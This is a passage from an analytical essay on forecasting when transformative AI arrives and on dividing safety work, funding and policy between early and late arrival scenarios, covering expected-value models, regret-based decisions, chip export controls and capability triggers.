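### Predictions that expected too much

*2025 in AI predictions* reaches the opposite conclusion from most of these studies, finding that nine of the twelve predictions it grades overestimated AI. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Someone on X thought that an AI agent called Manus could replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another person expected an AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but the best score was 37.2%. The list also includes Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code. The sceptic Gary Marcus was right that no single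 system would do more than four of ten difficult tasks he had helped to choose.

According to the collection, its predictions are subject to a selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the next year mostly expect a lot from AI. People who expect little to happen rarely say so, and nobody would repeat their predictions if they did.

Each edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if partly right predictions count as half.

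The forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for these predictions. A 48% success rate shows good calibration if they thought each prediction had an even chance, but serious overconfidence if they thought each was 80% likely. They deliberately choose unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing, so 48% may show considerable skill. They grade their own predictions but publish a reason for every verdict.

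Most of the wrong predictions expected events too soon. In 2023, for example, the forecasters predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this happened later. They scored highest on companies' products and behaviour (75%) and lowest on investment and geopolitics (38% each), though the last two scores are based on only four predictions each.

Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions an analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that had resolved by July 2021. The analysis found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The large underestimates came later, when language models began to improve quickly.

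### Why the errors differ

| Kind of question | Usual error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Much too low in 2021 and 2022, about right for 2025 | MATH, then FrontierMath |
| Mathematics research | Too low | Open problems solved in 2026 |
| Real work | Often too high among enthusiasts | Half of white-collar jobs replaced |
| Revenue | Too low | $16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion earned |
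| Public concern | Too high | 2% forecast, about 0.6% measured |

Companies can raise a benchmark score by working on it directly, and some have staff who do little else. Researchers also tend to design new tests around what current models can't do, so scores start low and have room to rise. In Steinhardt's contest, AI fell short of the forecast on only one benchmark, a test using altered images, which measures robustness rather than capability.

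Real work has fewer clear answers than benchmarks do, and mistakes in it do more harm. An agent that gets nine out of ten steps right might score well on a benchmark and still fail to secure a wedding venue. Revenue can grow quickly anyway, because a programmer may pay for a tool that speeds up part of the job. So adoption is a poor guide to whether AI can replace someone, and a company may give every employee an AI model and still need the whole staff.

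The results also depend on who made the forecasts. AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, and most of its forecasters were early in their careers and expected human-level AI soon. Those expectations probably made their forecasts more accurate on benchmarks but less accurate on public concern. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions, where assuming that little will change is often sensible. Experts who agree to publish a forecast may also be better informed than those who don't. Steinhardt thought this was one reason the experts who gave formal forecasts in 2022 did better than the colleagues he had talked to informally.

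It is hard to say how much of the improvement between 2022 and 2025 came from who took part, because the later forecasters had also seen the earlier ones fail. At least one participant in the 2022 tournament quoted Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

### One year's accuracy and AGI

Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking which kinds of forecaster do best on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, then giving their forecasts more weight on longer-range questions. So far, little evidence supports doing this for AGI. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks. The institute could easily have missed a modest link, though, because so few questions had resolved and the superforecasters and experts were so close in accuracy.

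Ege Erdil expects AGI much later than Eli Lifland of *AI 2027*, mainly because he thinks benchmark scores are weaker evidence of how close AGI is, so another year of rising scores won't settle their disagreement. Questions about messy work would test their views better. Dwarkesh Patel, for example, has given 2028 as his median date for AI that can do his small company's taxes from start to finish, including emailing people for missing receipts.

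The record of short-range forecasts counts against some arguments that AGI will arrive late. One such argument, that AI would struggle with mathematics for decades, no longer holds. The record does much less to weaken arguments based on AI's continuing lack of judgment or inability to learn on the job.

The tournament also included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought that outcome was far more likely.

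## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

People with equally good short-range records can disagree by decades about AGI, so anyone choosing a project has to allow for both early and late arrival. The standard method is to calculate each project's expected value. For every period in which AI might arrive, multiply the probability of that period by how much good the project would do if AI arrived then, and add up the results:

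*V* = Σ *p*(*t*) × *L*(*t*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that AI arrives in period *t*, *L*(*t*) is the project's leverage in that case, and Σ means the sum over all periods. The project with the highest *V* is the best choice. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to the probabilities than to the leverage, although the choice depends on both.

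### How leverage changes the choice

The invented forecast used earlier gives a 20% chance of arrival within three years, 30% between years 3 and 10, and 50% later. If work counts equally at every date, the team's seven-year project must be worth at least 1.5 of its one-year projects to be the better choice. The table shows how that ratio changes when the team thinks its work counts for more in some periods than in others.

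| Weight on years 0–3, years 3–10 and later | Short projects the long one must be worth |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.9 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 3.4 |
| 10, 3, 1 | 3.1 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1.2 |

Putting a heavy weight on the first three years favors the short project, because the long one can't finish by then. But even at ten times the weight, the team should still choose the long project if it is worth four short ones.

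Leverage can also differ between the projects. Suppose the long project is a training programme whose graduates go on to train others, so it does twice as much good if AGI arrives after year 10 as it does if AGI arrives in years 7 to 10. With equal weights, the programme is the better choice even if its value in years 7 to 10 is only 0.9 times the short project's.

The assumption that unfinished work is worthless may be too pessimistic for research. Nesov, in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could point future AIs doing research towards a good problem. If an unfinished project of either length kept a third of its value, the long one would have to be worth only 1.3 times as much as the short one to justify choosing it. Keeping that value depends on people trusting AI to do the research and having time to use the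 results.

### Ord's broad timelines

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that almost everyone should do this kind of planning with a wide spread of dates, which he calls broad timelines. His own median forecast is 2038 for AI that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

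Ord favors wide forecasts partly because well-informed people disagree so much. To justify a narrow forecast, someone would have to be nearly sure that equally capable people with other dates were wrong, but each side in a dispute between equals should expect to be wrong about half the time. Ord also notes that the experts' own forecasts are wide. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a lot, and Ord thinks averaging the three is a decent approach. The argument from disagreement is weaker for people with better evidence than their peers. Staff at AI companies, for example, sometimes know results months before anyone else, so a somewhat narrower forecast may be reasonable for them.

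Ord worries that a government minister who hears "we don't know" will feel free to assume whichever date is convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting within a year, and assumes it won't erupt because experts consider that credible too. Waiting for more certainty won't work either, since it probably won't come until AI is about to arrive, when only hasty measures are possible.

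Ord applies the argument to his own work. After *The Precipice* came out, he thought there was no time to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have its effect. He now thinks he overestimated the problem, because he sees about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

The discount depends heavily on the forecast. Kokotajlo's median in March 2026 was 2030, which would leave a book begun that month with less than half its value. But a book worth three times as much as the best quick project would still be the better choice. Ord says it isn't unusual for someone's best option to be several times better than the second best. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI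 timelines.

Slow projects can also grow. Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord picked these successes in hindsight, and many organisations founded in 2009 have disappeared. Any estimate of a slow project's value should include the chance that it fails for reasons unrelated to AI.

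Ord recommends hedging, which means giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little, but that AI safety specialists may already hedge too much and so underrate work that takes five or more years to produce results. He isn't sure about the specialists, because nobody has a full picture of what they all work on.

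A late arrival also changes which projects make sense. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models, and the next nine years could bring as much change. He therefore advises people to put less effort into plans tailored to today's leading companies and politicians, and to be less willing to compromise their values to please them. The effect of American limits on chip exports also depends on timelines. They may slow China down if AI arrives soon, but by 2035 they would have given China 13 years of extra incentive to build its own chip industry.

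### The case for concentrating on early arrival

If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, and the easiest useful work will still be undone. *How much to optimize for the short timelines scenario* gives this as the basic argument for acting as if timelines are short. The argument depends on diminishing returns, meaning each extra person adds less than the one before.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) estimates how strong the effect might be. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, its difficulty could plausibly lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Doubling the total work then adds about the same chance of solving the problem whether the total goes from 10 years of work to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. An extra year of work therefore raises that chance about a hundred times as much when the total is 10 years as when it is 1,000.

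He compared human-level AI arriving within 20 years with it arriving 20 to 70 years later. The value of extra work on the early case, relative to the late case, is the product of three ratios. He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate them.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival to late arrival | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to the early case and the late case | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
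| Total work the late case will receive to that of the early case | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, so extra work on early arrival came out about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought early arrival much less likely. The result varies greatly with the inputs, as the lowest estimates multiply to 0.12 and the highest to 153. There were also only eight estimates of the first ratio and five of each of the others.

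Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work. If someone increases the existing total by 1%, it stays 1% higher as the field grows, so extra work does as much good for a late arrival as for an early one. The comparison then depends on how much work each case has already had. The median estimate was that the late case had received three times as much. This gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which slightly favours work on late arrival. He thought the right answer lay between the two models.

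Cotton-Barratt's estimates are now more than ten years old. Ord's 2026 forecast gives more than half its probability to the next 20 years, so on his view the first ratio is above 1 rather than 0.22. That favours early work, but more people now do such work, which lowers its value. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought people were avoiding early scenarios partly because they feared looking silly if nothing happened. Ord's concern in 2026 is nearly the reverse. They could both be right, because the best use of extra effort depends on what others are doing at the time.

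A second argument for focusing on early arrival is that it is more dangerous. That seems likely, but it doesn't always make preparing for early arrival more valuable. Suppose that as people prepare, the chance of avoiding disaster rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. If it follows a logistic curve, the usual model for this shape, a little extra preparation helps in proportion to the chance of success times the chance of failure. If the risk of disaster is 30% with AI in 2027 and 10% with AI in 2035, extra preparation does about 2.3 times as much good in the 2027 case. If the risks are 95% and 60%, it does about five times as much good in the 2035 case, because almost nothing helps in 2027.

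In Delaney's account, someone who thinks disaster is unlikely overall should concentrate on unusually early arrival, where they should expect most of the danger, while someone who thinks disaster is almost certain should concentrate on the late dates that leave some hope. MIRI's decision to campaign for a halt fits the second case.

Delaney adds that the near future is easier to predict, and that people who prepare for early arrival can switch later if it doesn't happen, but can't regain time spent preparing for late arrival. Reasons to prepare for late arrival include that many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence in ten years, and that some work can only succeed in slow stages. Delaney finds the reasons to prepare for early arrival a bit stronger, and suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AI is 30% likely to have arrived.

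In the invented forecast, that date is a little over five years away. A team that planned only for that date would choose the one-year project even if the seven-year one were worth ten times as much. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic, and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across all dates.

### Forethought's reply

MacAskill and Mia Taylor replied to the case for early work in a research note for Forethought in January 2026, two months before Ord's essay. They accept that early scenarios are more neglected and riskier. But they argue that people who make this case overlook how much money, staff and understanding can grow before a late arrival, and how good the future would be if AI didn't take over.

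The note compares the scenarios described earlier, in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, progress will probably be very fast and come mostly from better software. People who care about safety will be fairly rich from investments in AI companies, but won't have time to spend most of the money well. By 2035, there may have been a slump in AI, and governments and businesses will have had about ten years to get used to systems at least as good as today's. By 2045, safety researchers will have had 20 years to improve their strategy, but they may have little influence if the leading developers are in China.

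MacAskill and Taylor distinguish two ways of doing good. One is to make an AI takeover less likely. The value of doing so is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. The other is to improve that future, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. This matters only if AI doesn't take over, so its value must be multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

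Each of them compared the value of the future at the three dates by estimating the chance of clearing four hurdles, assuming no AI takeover. They assumed that most of the future's expected value lies in the chance of an outcome close to the best possible, and that failing at any hurdle would rule out such an outcome.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
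| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Thinking well about values and reconciling different ones | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| All four | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

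Both rank the 2035 scenario above the 2027 one. They estimate that saving the future is worth 30% to 55% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good.

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should probably concentrate on the earlier date. They think donors should focus on dates closer to 2035, because a shortage of skilled people is likely to limit what money can do before 2027. Donors may later also be able to fund large numbers of AI systems to do research, without the delays of hiring and training people. For work on improving the future, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour dates more than ten years away, because humanity is more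 likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives later.

This advice is about leverage alone, but the formula also includes probabilities. Suppose a researcher gives the 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios chances of 20%, 50% and 30%, and could reduce the risk by 3, 1 and 0.5 points respectively. With Taylor's values, the researcher's leverage is more than twice as high in 2027 as in 2035, but after multiplying by the probabilities, the two scenarios matter about equally (0.126 against 0.135). If the researcher instead gave 2027 a 40% chance and 2035 a 30% chance, 2027 would matter about three times as much as 2035. The evidence METR published in November 2026 is a reason to change the probabilities in that direction, but it doesn't show that work in the 2027 scenario would achieve more.

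### How far the result depends on the estimates

The ranking of the three dates is fragile, although correcting one discrepancy in the note doesn't change it. The note gives Taylor's total for 2045 as 0.14, but her four estimates multiply to 0.16. Using 0.16 reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.

MacAskill and Taylor say the main drawback of late arrival is the greater influence of authoritarian governments, especially China's. Taylor gives China a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage in the 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios. If it does, she thinks there is about a 50% chance that a tiny group ends up in control. If the United States gains the advantage instead, she puts that chance at 22%, 10% and 7%. Using the American figures for both countries raises her 2045 total from 0.16 to about 0.20, still the lowest of the three, and widens 2035's lead over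 2027. China could affect the other hurdles too, so this tests only part of the assumption.

The last two hurdles matter much more. If Taylor and MacAskill had each given 2027 and 2035 the same chances of clearing them, 2035 would be only 4% better by Taylor's estimates and 6% better by MacAskill's. The note says that extreme concentration of power is the main drawback of early arrival, but its own row accounts for little of the difference, so its effect must come mostly through the row on values, where they also count less extreme concentration, such as control by 100 people. Taylor describes her figures for both hurdles as "illegible guesses". Raising her 2027 estimates from 57% to 66% and from 50% to 57% would put 2027 slightly ahead.

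MacAskill and Taylor expected this. They write that they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on another day, and that their main point is the need to consider the value of the future at all. They have a good case for that, since a reduction in risk is worth more when it saves a better future. Their numbers are too uncertain to justify moving anyone from one project to another. The different advice for researchers and donors is better supported because it is based mainly on how long it takes to hire people and start projects.

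### When to work and when to spend

Early work can also prepare for a late arrival. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord explained why the order of tasks matters. It is hard to see far ahead, so a researcher who starts decades early may work on the wrong danger, or on a problem that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought direct research at that time could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

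Other work is worth more if it comes early. Training and changes of direction help for longer the sooner they happen. An hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later. Research that has to proceed in stages also needs an early start, though Ord was least certain about this. He recommended leaving most direct research for later decades, except research that would show whether a danger was real or make the field respectable enough to grow.

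Ord based this advice on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. The record since then partly supports him. MIRI's theory from those years has been of little use in making today's neural networks safe, as his point about nearsightedness would suggest. But developers still train AI on people's preferences with the method that Christiano, Amodei and others published in 2017. Anyone who had followed Ord's advice strictly would have left that kind of research until about 2024.

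Donors have a similar choice between spending money now and investing it. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research slowly goes out of date, and influence fades faster, with a half-life of about 2.8 years. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The model searches for the spending plan with the highest chance of success across all arrival dates, giving somewhat less weight to later ones.

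| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The table gives the approximate share of its money the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending 3% at most. If the problem is harder, the funder should spend faster if it expects AGI early, but slower if it expects AGI late. Saving is of little use with only a few years to prepare, but with decades the funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

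The timing of spending also matters more when AGI is near. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best plan raised the model's score by 39% when the problem was of medium difficulty and the median AGI date was 2030. When the problem was hard and the median date was 2050, the best plan raised the score by less than 2%.

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote of his estimates that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The starting sum of $4 billion went wrong almost immediately. It was a share of the $32.3 billion counted as available to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Of that total, $17 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, and his company FTX collapsed less than three weeks after publication. Starting with half the money lowers the model's score, a discounted chance of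 success, from 0.32 to 0.22. The model also assumes that invested money grows smoothly, so it leaves out the risk of such a loss, which is a reason to spend sooner.

The model probably exaggerates how fast a real funder could spend well. It keeps the returns to spending fixed over time, although Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that funders lacked people to assess projects. Open Philanthropy had this shortage in 2022, and fixing it takes years.

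Keeping some money in reserve can still make sense if a clear warning comes shortly before AGI. In the model, a six-month warning during which the funder can spend 10% of its money improves the score by 36%. Cook and Corlouer were surprised to find that a funder expecting a warning should also spend faster beforehand. A reserve helps only if the funder recognises the warning and already knows what to spend it on.

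### One person's choice and a community's portfolio

A community can pursue many plans at once, even though each person usually has to pick one. Suppose 100 people work on AI safety, each on something that helps in only one of the invented forecast's three periods, and that returns diminish as in Cotton-Barratt's model. The best number of people for each period is then proportional to the period's probability times the leverage of work on it. With equal leverage, 20 people should prepare for the first three years, 30 for years 3 to 10 and 50 for later. If work on the first period has three times the leverage, the numbers are about 43, 21 and 36.

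But if each of the 100 people independently chose the period with the highest product of probability and leverage, all of them would prepare for the first three years. Even if they agreed on every number, nobody would work on the other periods, which together have an 80% chance. If 60 people already work on the first period and 20 on each of the others, the next person would do 2.5 times as much good by preparing for the last period as for the first. A community should therefore spread its effort even if it doesn't mind taking risks.

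People can specialise in early or late arrival according to what they are able to do. Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI companies and in important government posts should concentrate on very early arrival and school pupils on later dates, even if they all have the same forecast. Qureshi (2026), in *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, summarises similar advice from Todd, who considers three scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. A new graduate has far less influence today than a senior official, so they have more to gain from several years of training. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd encourages people to ask when their own impact will peak instead of exactly when AGI will arrive.

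*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* offers an exercise for newcomers, many of whom rush into urgent projects without the skills to add much. They estimate how likely AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, make the best plan for each date, and estimate how much good each plan would do. Then they multiply each plan's estimated good by the probability of its date and follow the plan with the highest result, which is what "argmax" refers to.

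The exercise can mislead people because it counts each plan's value only at the date the plan was made for. Suppose a student gives 2027, 2032 and 2042 chances of 20%, 45% and 35%, and thinks the matching plans would do 1, 4 and 6 units of good. The 2042 plan has the highest expected value at 2.1, compared with 1.8 for the 2032 plan and 0.2 for the 2027 plan. But if the 2032 plan would still do 3 units of good in 2042, its expected value rises to about 2.9, and the student should choose it as long as the 2042 plan does nothing by 2032.

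Many projects would be useful for more than one arrival date. Forethought's note gives the example of research aimed at early arrival, which also trains people who can move to other problems if AI takes longer. Work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early, because a half-built field or a half-trained student may be little help in 2027. That is a good reason for many individuals to start with urgent work, but some slow work, such as founding a field, still needs people to begin it years before it is likely to matter.

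Organisations that advise many people affect how the whole field divides its effort between early and late arrival. When 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AI, its reasons included the plausibility of AGI by 2030 and the chance to influence AGI before laws and norms are settled. Thousands of readers acting on that advice could change the division a great deal, although one graduate hardly would. An adviser with that many readers needs to know what they are already doing as well as when AGI might arrive.

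## Policies that do not depend on a date

Using expected value to choose between planning for early and late AI arrival requires a probability for each date. A government department or a group of companies may never agree on those probabilities. Researchers call this deep uncertainty, where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how likely different futures are or how their actions would affect the results.

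Robust decision making, a method developed largely at the research institute RAND, starts with the policies instead of the forecast. Analysts test each policy in many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) say they think the usual approach of predicting first and acting afterwards leads to deadlock when people argue about the prediction and to overconfidence when they don't.

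### How to stress-test a plan

In 2005 a water agency in Southern California made a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. Two years later RAND helped it test the plan, using steps that anyone could apply to an AI policy.

The agency first listed its options and defined failure as a total cost at least 20% above its best estimate. RAND then built a computer model and ran the 2005 plan through 200 futures with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and how much of the plan the agency would carry out. The plan failed in about 120 of them. Nobody knew how likely each future was, so this doesn't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

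Of six uncertain factors, only a combination of three caused the failures: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imported water. Any one of these alone did little harm.

The agency could then revise the plan. RAND tried a version that kept the same early investments but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set size. The number of failures fell to about 30. The agency finally chose a version with extra recycling and water storage, which had 25 failures. Even customers who doubted climate change supported it.

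That last result makes the approach attractive for AI policy, where people who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2060 have to live under the same policies. But the water agency had a decent model of how rain becomes drinking water, and nobody has an equally good model of how a safety rule changes what happens when AGI arrives. The agency could also wait five years between reviews, which may be too long for AI policy.

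A rough model can still show which disagreements matter. In 2007, when Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, RAND varied 17 uncertain factors in its model. Only two made much difference to whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money: the chance of a very large attack, and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. Two government bodies had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed Congress would pay those owners nothing. If they had assumed almost any other level of payment, they would have reached the opposite conclusion.

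### Regret

Policies can be compared without probabilities by their regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have. Suppose a funder can pay for an emergency programme to make current AI safer, a slow programme that trains researchers and officials, or half of each. The table gives invented payoffs for three arrival dates. The last column uses the earlier invented forecast of 20%, 30% and 50%.

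| Policy | Within 3 years | 3 to 10 years | Later | Worst regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 50 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 37 |
| Half of each | 25 | 50 | 65 | 35 | 52.5 |
| Slow programme | 0 | 60 | 100 | 50 | 68 |

The emergency programme's regret is greatest if AI arrives late, when it achieves 30 and the slow programme would have achieved 100. A funder who wants to minimise the worst regret should fund half of each. A funder who trusts the forecast and maximises expected value should choose the slow programme. A third rule, max-min, picks the policy whose worst result is best, which is the emergency programme because it never achieves less than 30. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of methods in climate economics, warns that this rule is often too conservative.

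Since the mixed policy's payoffs are the average of the other two, no forecast would give it the highest expected value. Minimising regret favours it because that rule ignores how likely each date is. If everyone agreed that AI had only a 1% chance of arriving within three years, the rule would still choose half of each policy. The rule is a poor guide for people who have real evidence about dates, even if they disagree about what the evidence shows.

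The funder can apply the rule to people's forecasts instead. Suppose one adviser gives early arrival a 20% chance and another gives it 60%, and both divide the rest between the later periods in the same ratio. Choosing the emergency programme over the slow one loses 31 points of expected value by the first adviser's forecast. Choosing the slow programme over the emergency one loses 9.5 points by the second adviser's. The slow programme now has the smallest worst-case regret, so the two advisers might agree on it even if they still disagree about timelines.

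A policy's regret also depends on which other policies it is compared with. If someone proposes a fourth policy worth 130 if AI arrives late and nothing otherwise, the slow programme replaces the mixed one as the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, even though the new policy is not the best choice under either rule. A funder should therefore be suspicious of a result that changes when someone adds an unattractive option.

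### Export controls on AI chips

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Ord worries that these controls will backfire if AI arrives late enough for China to have built its own chip industry. A stress test would compare keeping the controls, dropping them, and restricting the machines while selling China chips somewhat behind the best.

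There is good evidence that the controls have made computing power scarce in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In June 2025 a US official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Analysts estimate that Nvidia sold China about a million deliberately weakened chips in 2024. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones in mid-2026, although nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls.

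There is also evidence that the chip export controls are backfiring. China set up a new state chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, though he had a commercial interest in saying so. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chip-making machine. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

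But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, so some of this would have happened anyway. How much would have happened affects whether the controls are worth keeping. Suppose they do 10 units of good if AI arrives by 2030 and 5 units of harm if it arrives after 2035. Ignoring the years between, the controls are worth keeping if the chance of early arrival is above one in three. If China would have built half of its new capacity without them, the harm falls to 2.5 units and the threshold falls to one in five. Two officials with the same timeline could therefore disagree about the controls just because they disagree about how much China would have built anyway.

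The test also suggests treating chips and chipmaking machines separately. Restricting the machines holds back China's chip industry directly, so it should lose less of its value if AI arrives late. Selling slightly older chips gives Chinese companies more computing power now but reduces demand for Huawei's chips later. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. That looks like a mistake if timelines are short. Officials who disagree about AGI can still agree to watch how many good AI chips China makes and whether its new machine works.

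### Capability triggers

The funder in the invented example could also choose an adaptive policy, starting with the slow programme but moving its people to emergency work if AI passes some test. Suppose this achieves 30, 55 and 90 at the three dates. Its expected value is 67.5, almost as high as the slow programme's, and its worst regret is only 20. But if AI arrives early and the warning doesn't come in time, the policy achieves nothing and its worst regret rises to 50, the same as the slow programme's.

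A capability trigger is a commitment to act when AI shows, or is expected to show, a stated ability, whatever the date. The leading AI companies have built their safety policies around such triggers. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how Anthropic moves models up through AI Safety Levels, OpenAI rates risks as High or Critical, and Google DeepMind watches for Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches a threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as tighter security or limits on use, or hold the model back.

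Sarma and colleagues recommend this approach for dangerous abilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. They would tie help for workers to actual job losses and wages instead. But retraining and unemployment insurance take years of legislation to set up, so a government that waited for layoffs would start too late. They would fund research and computing infrastructure steadily whatever the timeline, since stopping and starting is expensive.

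They also suggest points at which people with long timelines should reconsider, such as when AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. The first may come soon, since METR found in November 2026 that models could finish tasks of about a working week.

**Tests can lag behind abilities.** This is already happening with the measure that Sarma and colleagues' example relies on. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update describes the abilities most relevant to AI research as "harder to measure". A company that waits for a clear test result may not get one, because the test can stop giving clear results before the model becomes dangerous.

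A vague threshold causes a different problem, because people can argue about whether AI has crossed it. In August 2026 Anthropic's public and private estimates of its own acceleration were just below a doubling, one of its thresholds. Uncertainty about a threshold also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to pay into a common fund to avoid a climate disaster. When they didn't know how much money was needed, contributions collapsed, even though the players understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

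Preparation may also take longer than the warning period. Suppose a company needs a year to build safeguards against AI that can work alone on projects of 20 working days. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task AI can do grows about tenfold in a year, so the company has to start when AI can manage two-day projects. If it assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months, as one of the *AI 2027* models did, it would wait until AI could manage projects of a little over three days and would finish more than two months late.

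So a trigger still requires a forecast, but a narrower one, of how long it takes to get from the warning to the danger rather than when AGI will arrive. People have a better record on questions covering a year or so, but on tests of AI ability they have usually expected too little progress. That is the more dangerous mistake here, because it means overestimating the time left after the warning.

One remedy is to act on expected abilities as well as observed ones, as Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress allows. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this judgment on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what current models had done.

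Acting on expectations gives a company more time to prepare, but it also makes the trigger depend on the company's own forecast, which outsiders can hardly check while most of the evidence is secret. A company could delay costly safeguards by forecasting slower progress. In this case Anthropic did the opposite and declared the threshold met before it was sure the models had reached it. That is some evidence of good faith, though how Anthropic acts on the declaration will be better evidence.

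### Making triggers work outside one company

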